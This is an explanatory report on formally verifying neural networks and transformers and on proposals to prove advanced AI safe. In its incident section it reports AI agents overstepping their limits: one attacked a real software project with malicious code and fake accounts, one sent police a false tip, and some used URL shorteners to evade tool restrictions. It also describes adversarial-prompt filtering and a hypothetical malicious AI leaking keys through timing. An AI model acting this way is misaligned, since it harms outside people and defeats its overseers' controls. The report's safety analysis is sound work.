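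Most benchmarks are still open-loop, meaning they check the network alone rather than a system it controls. The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, including the original ten ACAS Xu properties. At least ten check that a network's answer stays the same after small changes to an image or text. Two test the verifiers themselves on problems with known answers, where a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. Only two mainly test whether a controlled system stays safe or stable. A separate yearly competition covers networks that control physical systems, but four tools took part in 2026, compared with 13 in the main competition.

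The competition also couldn't check properties that compare two networks, or two runs of the same one, because the old format for writing properties couldn't express them. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that can, and the 2026 competition added "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in the new format. Judging by their names, these benchmarks compare networks or runs and still leave out the aircraft's motion.

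One of the two control benchmarks shows how checkability can also shape the environment model. The verifier must prove that a certain quantity decreases at every step of a small drone's flight, like the energy of a ball settling in a bowl. If it does, the drone settles too, so a property of a single step implies something about the whole flight. The drone's real equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers replaced them with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone. The problem then contains only the kind of neuron that verifiers handle best, but the proof doesn't cover any difference between that network and a real drone.

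## What has been proved about transformer language models

ACAS Xu has seven inputs and five possible advisories. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, outputs text and accepts up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows roughly 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different inputs. Researchers have proved several kinds of theorem about such models, but most apply to very small models or single components, or establish only which computation took place.

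GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and updates these lists in a series of blocks. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small ordinary neural network that treats each token separately. A head computes a query, a key and a value from every token. To update a token, it combines that token's query with the key of each token it can read, which gives a score sⱼ for each one. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

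aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by aⱼ. After the last block, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some smaller transformers are classifiers, which return a label instead.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A neuron in the ACAS Xu networks multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, whereas an attention head multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Softmax also introduces exponentials and a division.

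Suppose a head reads two tokens. The first has score 0 and value 0. An attacker can change the second by an amount t between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives it score t and value 1 − t. A method that bounds each step separately reasons like this:

1. The second token's weight is at most e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.62.
2. Its value is at most 1.5.
3. The output is therefore at most 0.62 × 1.5 = 0.93.

The weight is largest at t = 0.5 and the value is largest at t = −0.5, so the two maxima can't occur together. The true maximum output is 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.57, at t = −0.5. If the label changes when the output passes 0.7, the label can't change here, but this method can't prove it.

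Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out that existing verifiers for transformers give no limit on how loose their bounds can be, so an assessor who sees a weak certificate can't tell whether the model is fragile or the method is crude. Ataei's method tracks weights and values together and has a proven limit on its error. It gave tighter bounds than standard bound propagation on all 144 of GPT-2 small's heads, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The theorem covers one head at a time, and it applies to changes in the head's numerical inputs, not in the text a user types.

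### What the proofs cover

The table lists the main kinds of property, with a model for each.

| Property | Model | Year |
|---|---|---|
| A sentiment label stays the same when one word's embedding moves slightly | Whole classifiers with up to 3 layers | 2020 |
| A filter still flags a harmful prompt after somebody adds text to it | Any filter, including one built on Llama 2 | 2023 |
| A model picks the largest number in a list with at least a stated accuracy | Whole models with 1 layer | 2024 |
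| A provider got an output by running a declared model architecture | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 2025 |
| A finding about what a head attends to also holds for nearby inputs | Heads of BERT-tiny, a very small model | 2026 |
| A head's output stays within a stated bound | Each head of GPT-2 small, separately | 2026 |

The largest transformer language model with a formally proved property is DeepSeek-V3, but that property does not establish whether the model's output is true or harmless. The strongest property proved about a model's own behaviour is guaranteed accuracy over every possible input, and researchers have proved it only for one-layer models on a toy task.

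### A certificate for a film review

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first robustness verifier for transformers. They trained classifiers to label film and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Their verifier replaces each product and each softmax step with linear upper and lower bounds and propagates these through the network. It then computes a certified radius, the distance that one word's embedding can move without changing the label.

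They also replaced the original word with each word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives averages over ten reviews.

| Reviews | Layers | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the label | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| Film | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| Film | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
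| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The bounds loosen with each layer. Plain interval bounds were far looser, giving a radius of less than a billionth for the three-layer Yelp model.

For a word in a film review with the average distances for the three-layer model, the label provably can't change within 0.173 of the word's embedding. The researchers tried every word between 0.173 and 0.590 and none changed the label, but some list of numbers that corresponds to no word might. The closest word that does change it is at 0.590.

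The certificate guarantees only that this classifier's label won't change if a word is swapped for another whose embedding lies within 0.173 of the original's. The label may still be wrong, since the model is right about 84% of the time. If no other word lies that close, the only text the certificate covers is the original review, so it is vacuous in practice.

When only one word is swapped, trying every word in the vocabulary is more informative than the certificate. The certificate becomes useful when several words change. A 16-word review has 120 pairs of positions, so a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 48 billion two-word substitutions. Shi and colleagues certified a radius of 0.083 for two words in the three-layer film-review model without testing any of these substitutions.

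They didn't attempt BERT, a widely used model from Google, because it was too hard to verify tightly. They also removed part of a standard step called layer normalization from their own models, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. As with ACAS Xu, the tool influenced the choice of what to verify.

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues improved the bounds with zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the connections between values that plain ranges lose. They certified classifiers against synonym swaps. Work on tighter bounds continues, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

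Ataei finds the exact worst case for a single attention head when each word can be replaced from a list of synonyms. If each of 20 words has 10 candidates, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, but the method needs only about 2,000 scores because each score depends on only two words. This shortcut doesn't extend to a whole model, because after the first block each token's representation can depend on all the words the earlier heads read.

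The choice of input set can matter as much as the tightness of the bound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about a head on one input and proves that they hold for a set of nearby inputs. In a test on BERT-tiny, proofs over a ball of radius 0.002 around the input could not distinguish two heads, but proofs over sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence could. Paraphrases are also closer to what users do than small changes to an embedding.

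### Proving how accurate a tiny model is

Suppose a model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. Running it on all 16,777,216 possible sequences proves its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ sequences, which is too many to run, so a proof has to take fewer steps than checking each one.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, uses an explanation of how a model works to shorten proofs of its performance. For a model that finds the largest number in a sequence, the explanation might be that the attention head gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A verifier program can then check how much more weight the larger number gets in each pair, such as 40 and 39, and combine the results without running the model on every sequence. Where the explanation leaves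 something out, the program assumes the worst case.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound still holds if the explanation is wrong, though it will be low, so an assessor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the explanation. This would be valuable if the explanation came from a more capable AI.

Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer, attention-only transformers. Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small contributions with no pattern that an explanation could use. A proof must assume that these errors all combine in the worst possible way, and their total soon becomes too large for the proof to establish anything useful. The researchers suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

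### A filter that survives added text

An attacker may get a harmful request past a filter by adding text that confuses it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), by Kumar and colleagues, presents a defence called erase-and-check. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the defence works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run it again, then the last two, and so on up to 20.
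3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

The proof is short. If the filter flags the original request and the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the filter flags it. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's internals, so it holds for a filter of any size, as with randomized smoothing.

The defence can block more harmless prompts than the filter would alone. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on the different versions are independent, the defence blocks about 10% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as they erased more tokens, especially with Llama 2 as the filter. They give running time as the main limitation. If the attacker can put three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the defence must check 166,751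 versions.

The certificate guarantees that the filter will catch requests it would have caught anyway, but it doesn't cover rephrased requests. A filter that flags every request would also have a perfect certificate.

### Limits on any method

Some results limit what any verifier can do in general. Ataei proved that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. This holds even with two tokens, if each of their numbers can vary within its own range. Under the same assumption, once the attention score can move by between about 1.1 and 2, no fast method can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range. The difficulty comes from multiplying a changing query by a changing key. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case quickly, even with the softmax.

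*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether any input makes a given transformer answer "yes". Many safety questions have this form, such as whether any prompt makes a model reveal a password. For idealized transformers, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case. It becomes decidable if the inputs have a maximum length or the model calculates with numbers of a fixed width, as real models do. However, decidability guarantees only that some procedure finishes, and that procedure may be as impractical as trying all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs to GPT-2.

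These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out a proof about a particular model. For a model that generates text, one must also decide what to prove. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a property is to hold. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations of a single prompt, so any such check has to leave most of them out.

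### Proving which model produced an answer

A company that charges for a large model could secretly run a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can convince customers that the computation was done correctly without revealing the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately and links the layers with cryptographic tags, so that each layer has to start from the previous layer's output. For a 12-layer model, the proofs take up about 83 kilobytes. The system replaces softmax and some other functions with lookup tables, so the proofs apply to a close approximation of the model.

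According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), the first proof of this kind for a complete transformer was for GPT-2, and a later system handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that supports DeepSeek-V3 and produces proofs whose size and checking time don't grow with the model.

Making the proofs is slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it quotes an estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe a lighter scheme in *TensorCommitments* that adds less than 1% to the running time of Llama 2, but they tested its resistance to attacks experimentally.

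*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a gap in what the proof shows. The proof shows only that some hidden weights produce this output in the declared architecture, and those weights need not be the ones the company advertised. A published tag for the weights closes the gap only if someone trustworthy has confirmed that the tag belongs to the advertised model. Even then, the customer learns that the answer came from that model but not whether to believe it.

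### Would any of this have prevented the reported failures?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives AI agents hacking exercises to find out what they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times in July 2026 with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

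Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four other kinds of failure, all on real websites. Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. The table pairs each failure with a property that would have ruled it out, stated first in everyday language and then in a narrower form.

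| Failure | What the model should not do | Narrower property |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a software project during a test | Act against anyone outside the test | No traffic leaves the simulated network |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real site, such as a false murder tip to the police | Give false information to the authorities | The browsing tool submits no forms |
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | Use a site in ways its owner hasn't allowed | The tool contacts only listed sites |
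| Got round a token or a fee to reach data | Take data it has no right to | The tool contacts only listed sites |
| Used URL shorteners to get round limits in its fetch tool | Evade a restriction | The tool checks the address where each request ends up |

Nobody can yet state the properties in the middle column in a formal language, because that would require definitions of "against", "false" and "allowed" that cover the whole internet. Even with those definitions, no method for transformers could prove the properties for a model the size of Mythos 5. Programmers can formally state everything in the last column, and the methods behind seL4 or an ordinary model checker could prove it. Those proofs would cover a firewall or a browsing tool and would hold whatever model was used.

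The narrow properties have problems too. "No traffic leaves" was false because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, not because a proof was missing. AISI has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. A model that followed them perfectly could still have sent the tip, so the specification was weak. A ban on forms would have stopped the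 tip but blocked most search boxes too. It would also assume that requesting a page never changes anything on a server, which is untrue of some sites.

URL shorteners show how a specification for a tool can be too weak. Suppose a fetch tool may open only sites on a list, and a proof shows that it checks every address it receives. If the list includes a URL shortener, a short link passes the check and can then redirect to any site. The specification has to cover every address in the chain of redirects.

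None of the proved properties of transformers would have helped. A zero-knowledge proof would only have confirmed that Mythos 5 wrote the malicious code. A robustness certificate would have guaranteed that the model took the same action after small changes to the input, whether or not that action was harmful. Erase-and-check protects against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request, but AISI's testers had given the model a legitimate exercise.

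A property about the model's own reasoning would have been no safer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, so those runs would have vacuously satisfied the rule "never attack people you have concluded are real". It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

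Testing works better than proof for failures this common, provided the test keeps the model away from real targets. A failure that occurs in 9 of 43 runs has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. That is possible for a test, but a coding agent that submits changes to public software projects needs the same access that Mythos 5 misused. An agent proved to send no traffic out of its network could not do that job.

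## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe

A verified firewall can limit where an AI agent sends its traffic, but it doesn't make the agent safe to put in charge of a laboratory. Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do to the world, even when the systems are more intelligent than the people using them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

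The case for proofs starts from the limits of testing. Testers worked on ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. The precedent is stronger evidence for better models than for proofs, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

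### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It is an environment model that also covers consequences.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

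seL4's specification describes what the kernel does, and people have to work out separately whether that prevents harm. A safety specification would describe the harm itself, so it is closer to what Jackson and Zave call the requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how likely they are to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
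|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned model, which people test against scientific models | Plain-language rules that an AI system interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
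| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Formal logic with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
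| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what it hasn't covered |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. But a high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model establishes only that the system behaves well in a simulator that nobody understands.

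### The argument that proof is the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets its specification. People write the specification with help from AI, and hardware runs only code that has a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, because the internals of language models seem too messy to verify.

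Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control advanced AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable and malicious system may well find it. This is right about a mathematical description of the computer, although a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. But a proof about the description doesn't rule out an attack that uses something the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible", but two programs running on seL4 can pass a secret through the processor's cache, which is provably impossible in the hardware model.

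### A machine that never makes dangerous DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads the virus with drones. They would demand a proof of safety at every stage, including from the machine that makes the DNA. Such a machine takes an order, which is a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and builds the matching molecule. Its maker might want to prove this:

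For every order s, if the machine makes s, then s is not dangerous.

It is fairly easy to verify a program that refuses orders according to a precise rule, but much harder to define "dangerous" precisely enough to write that rule.

| "Dangerous" means | Who decides | What the assessor has to read | What the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order matches an entry on a list of known pathogens | The experts who keep the list | The list and the matching rule | Anything harmful that isn't on the list |
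| A neural network rates the order as harmful | Whoever trained the network | Weights that nobody can interpret | The network's mistakes |
| The order raises the expected number of illnesses above a limit in a world model | Whoever built the model and set the limit | A model of bodies, laboratories and societies | Whatever the model leaves out |

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI agent verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. Their specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept sequences that could benefit health. Some viral sequences fit both descriptions, because vaccine developers need them, so no system could meet both requirements. Somebody has to decide which consideration matters more, and for which customers, and Dalrymple and colleagues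 would ideally leave such choices to public deliberation. Dropping the requirement to accept beneficial sequences would remove the conflict, but then a system that refuses every order would meet the specification.

The proof also depends on physics. Chemical synthesis makes random errors, so the molecule may differ from the one ordered. Somebody could replace the control board with one that doesn't run the verified program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. They list proving that a device detects every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

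Assumptions about people are harder to justify. The theorem doesn't cover what a customer does with the DNA after it leaves the machine, or what another laboratory makes on a machine without the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want global standards for hardware that checks proofs, but no proof can establish that every country enforces those standards.

### Models of bodies and societies

The most common objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for the hazards that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to the talk, scientists have not identified about 40% of human RNA. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell with a minimal genome, but a human body has about 36 trillion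 cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

A model of a body also needs measurements of that body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on further facts about human cells. AI has since made proofs much easier to find, but easier proofs don't supply the missing measurements.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the DNA machine's model is wrong about at most one order in 10,000, the probability that nothing goes wrong in 10,000 orders is at least about 37%. Raising that bound to 99% requires a model that is wrong about at most one order in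 a million.

This works if errors occur at random. A terrorist would look for the orders that the model gets wrong, and then ε would no longer be small. It is also difficult to estimate ε for pathogens that don't exist yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever action people choose. The drawback is the same as for braking in RSS, where allowing for every possible stop would make following distances too long for normal traffic. A DNA machine that allowed for everything a customer might do would have to refuse many harmless orders.

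Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Even if such models are possible, people might not be able to understand them. The AI system could also succeed with a rough model by correcting its plan as it went, whereas a proof requires the model to be right about every plan the specification covers.

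Proponents' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee.

### Hazards without a definition, and monitoring

Some harms are hard to define even with a perfect model of the world. An authentic photograph can mislead people if its caption gives the wrong date, so a rule that a chatbot may share only genuine pictures wouldn't prevent misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that simpler stand-ins for it tend to fail once a capable system optimizes for them.

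They answer that engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between two cars even though they can't define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. They also propose starting with narrow uses. Besides the ambitious DNA example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, a guarantee that uses the list definition from the table. They also suggest AI chips that work only in permitted places or stop after a set time.

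Monitoring can catch some false assumptions after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking whether observations still fit the world model, and handing control to a simpler backup system if they don't. They would also limit how long a system may run before it must be verified again. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping a versioned record of important assumptions, because changes in hardware or software can make a true assumption false. They would also use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements. For example, an agent may pay a large refund before anyone realizes that such refunds need human approval.

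Monitoring is most useful when it gives warning before harm occurs. The DNA machine's owner could sequence samples of its output to check that they match the orders, but if the mistake is in the model of disease, the first warning may be an outbreak.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

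In late 2025 ARIA stopped an £18 million competition to fund one non-profit organization to develop the programme's machine learning. Dalrymple explains in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the organization would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

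ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had turned out to be wrong.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to strengthen society's defences by giving large numbers of AI agents the tools to write and verify software. The work may extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in 2027.

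The thesis describes languages for world models, a database for proofs and interfaces for human reviewers, all still in development. It reports no finished AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The team on one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. Ammann cites an older US project, HACMS, as evidence that verification can work in practice. In that project, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

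ARIA is currently inviting proposals, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, from teams to build software with machine-checked security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each system, which should expose some assumptions that the proofs leave untested.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so it isn't evidence that world models of physical systems fail. But the programme has put off much of the work that would have tested them.

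### Checking a proof and judging its statement

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has about 13 million lines, which according to Anthropic contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. A person reading one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would need about two and a half years to finish it, and might not understand any of it.

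People can accept the theorem without reading its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people only need to understand the specification and the proof checker, and that a checker for one proof language, Metamath, takes about 300 lines of Python. Checkers can have bugs, and a bug in Lean allowed Trail of Bits to produce a false proof of this same theorem.

The statement itself takes one line:

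For all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

An assessor can understand the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with school mathematics and can look up how Lean defines whole numbers and powers. Mistakes in it are also easy to notice. The statement would be false if it allowed n = 2, because 3² + 4² = 5², or a = 0, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what the theorem should say, so they can check the formal version against that.

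A short safety specification can also depend on a long world model. A specification for the DNA machine might read: "In world model M, the probability that the machine's products start an epidemic is below one in a million per year." This has no precise meaning without M, so the assessor has to judge M as well. M might contain millions of lines about cells, laboratories and travel, most of which an AI system might have written. The proof checker would only confirm that the bound follows from M. It wouldn't detect that M gives a virus the wrong incubation period, or that M's definition of "epidemic" excludes diseases of crops.

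Dalrymple and colleagues reserve their highest verifier level for proofs that people can read, although they note that level 9 is enough for a formal proof because a small checker can replace the reader. No such checker exists for the world model or the specification, where human understanding matters most. Ammann similarly writes that as proofs grow, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One of the programme's open problems is how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them.

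### What narrow claims gain and lose

An assessor who can't judge M can still accept the claim that the DNA machine refuses every order matching an entry on a published list. Biologists can inspect the list, programmers can test the matching rule, and outsiders can submit harmless trial entries to see whether the machine refuses them. The guarantee doesn't depend on the intentions of the AI that wrote the program, and it would remain useful if the more ambitious plans failed.

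The most obvious gap is that a list of pathogens doesn't cover new ones. People may also choose claims because the tools can prove them, as probably happened with ACAS Xu.

A narrow specification also leaves the program's author a lot of freedom, which matters more if the author is a capable AI system with bad intentions. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure that communicates over the internet. Suppose its specification is that the firewall passes on a message if, and only if, the sender holds the right key. Many programs satisfy this. A careless programmer might write one whose response times accidentally reveal something about the key. A malicious AI could search for one whose response times reveal the whole key, and its proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the assessor would have to anticipate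 the problem and add a specification about timing.

Narrow claims also restrict what people can use AI for. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A developer that offered only verified programs would, on this view, lose out to competitors offering generally capable AI. A gatekeeper that let through only outputs with proofs could pass a sorting program or a firewall but would have to block most medical advice, because nobody can yet formally specify good advice.

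## How assessors judge a specification

A weak specification can pass every check inside a proof assistant. Vacuity and coverage tools look for behaviour that the specification leaves open within a model, and traceability checks find written requirements that nobody implemented, but neither can find a hazard that nobody wrote down. The assessor has to look for those hazards, and records of past failures suggest that they often exist.

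### How often specifications are at fault

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged from the 1995 first edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 15 incidents (44%). Changes after the system entered service caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

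Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while testing Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In about half of them, the software had the right function but performed it wrongly. The main reason was that programmers had not recognized or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of the errors of that sort, a requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

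*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop) covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace. Prokop and two NASA teams judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of them, including some involving missing requirements or situations that nobody had anticipated. Only 18% of the incidents were programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. A proof that code meets its specification would help most directly with that 18%. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) had already found that most errors that survive until late in development are cases of omitted logic.

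*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 deployed, formally verified systems, including CompCert and seL4. In 22 of them, the developers had to rely on unverified elements. Manual inspection exposed three bugs in the specification of Ironclad Apps, a set of verified security programs. The developers of a driverless shuttle train at Roissy airport near Paris found errors in their formal version of requirements written in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the other teams searched for such errors.

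### Why no count gives a general rate

All the counts start from known errors or systems that somebody chose to write about. Calculating a rate would also require the number of specifications in use. If HSE's 15 faulty specifications came from 1,000 control systems, 1.5% of the specifications caused an incident, but if they came from 100,000, only 0.015% did. HSE also chose its cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Even a random sample of 34 cases would leave the 44% uncertain by about 17 points either way.

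Accident investigators don't always look for a faulty specification. Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents involving software, noticed that several spacecraft accident reports implicated the software but never investigated how it was developed. According to NASA training slides from 2022, little literature describes software errors in real-time avionics.

Prokop's list includes every incident the teams could find with credible documentation, but the Warsaw accident isn't on it. Prokop also acknowledges that some labels are subjective. For example, the 737 MAX is among the 16% labelled "unknown-unknowns", problems that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, although a simulator could have tested Boeing's assumption about pilots.

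The share also depends on what counts as a requirements problem. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and the most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight.

| What the report revealed | Rover tests (326 reports) | Spacecraft in flight (189 reports) |
|---|---|---|
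| Missing requirement, and engineers changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| Missing requirement, and engineers changed the operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
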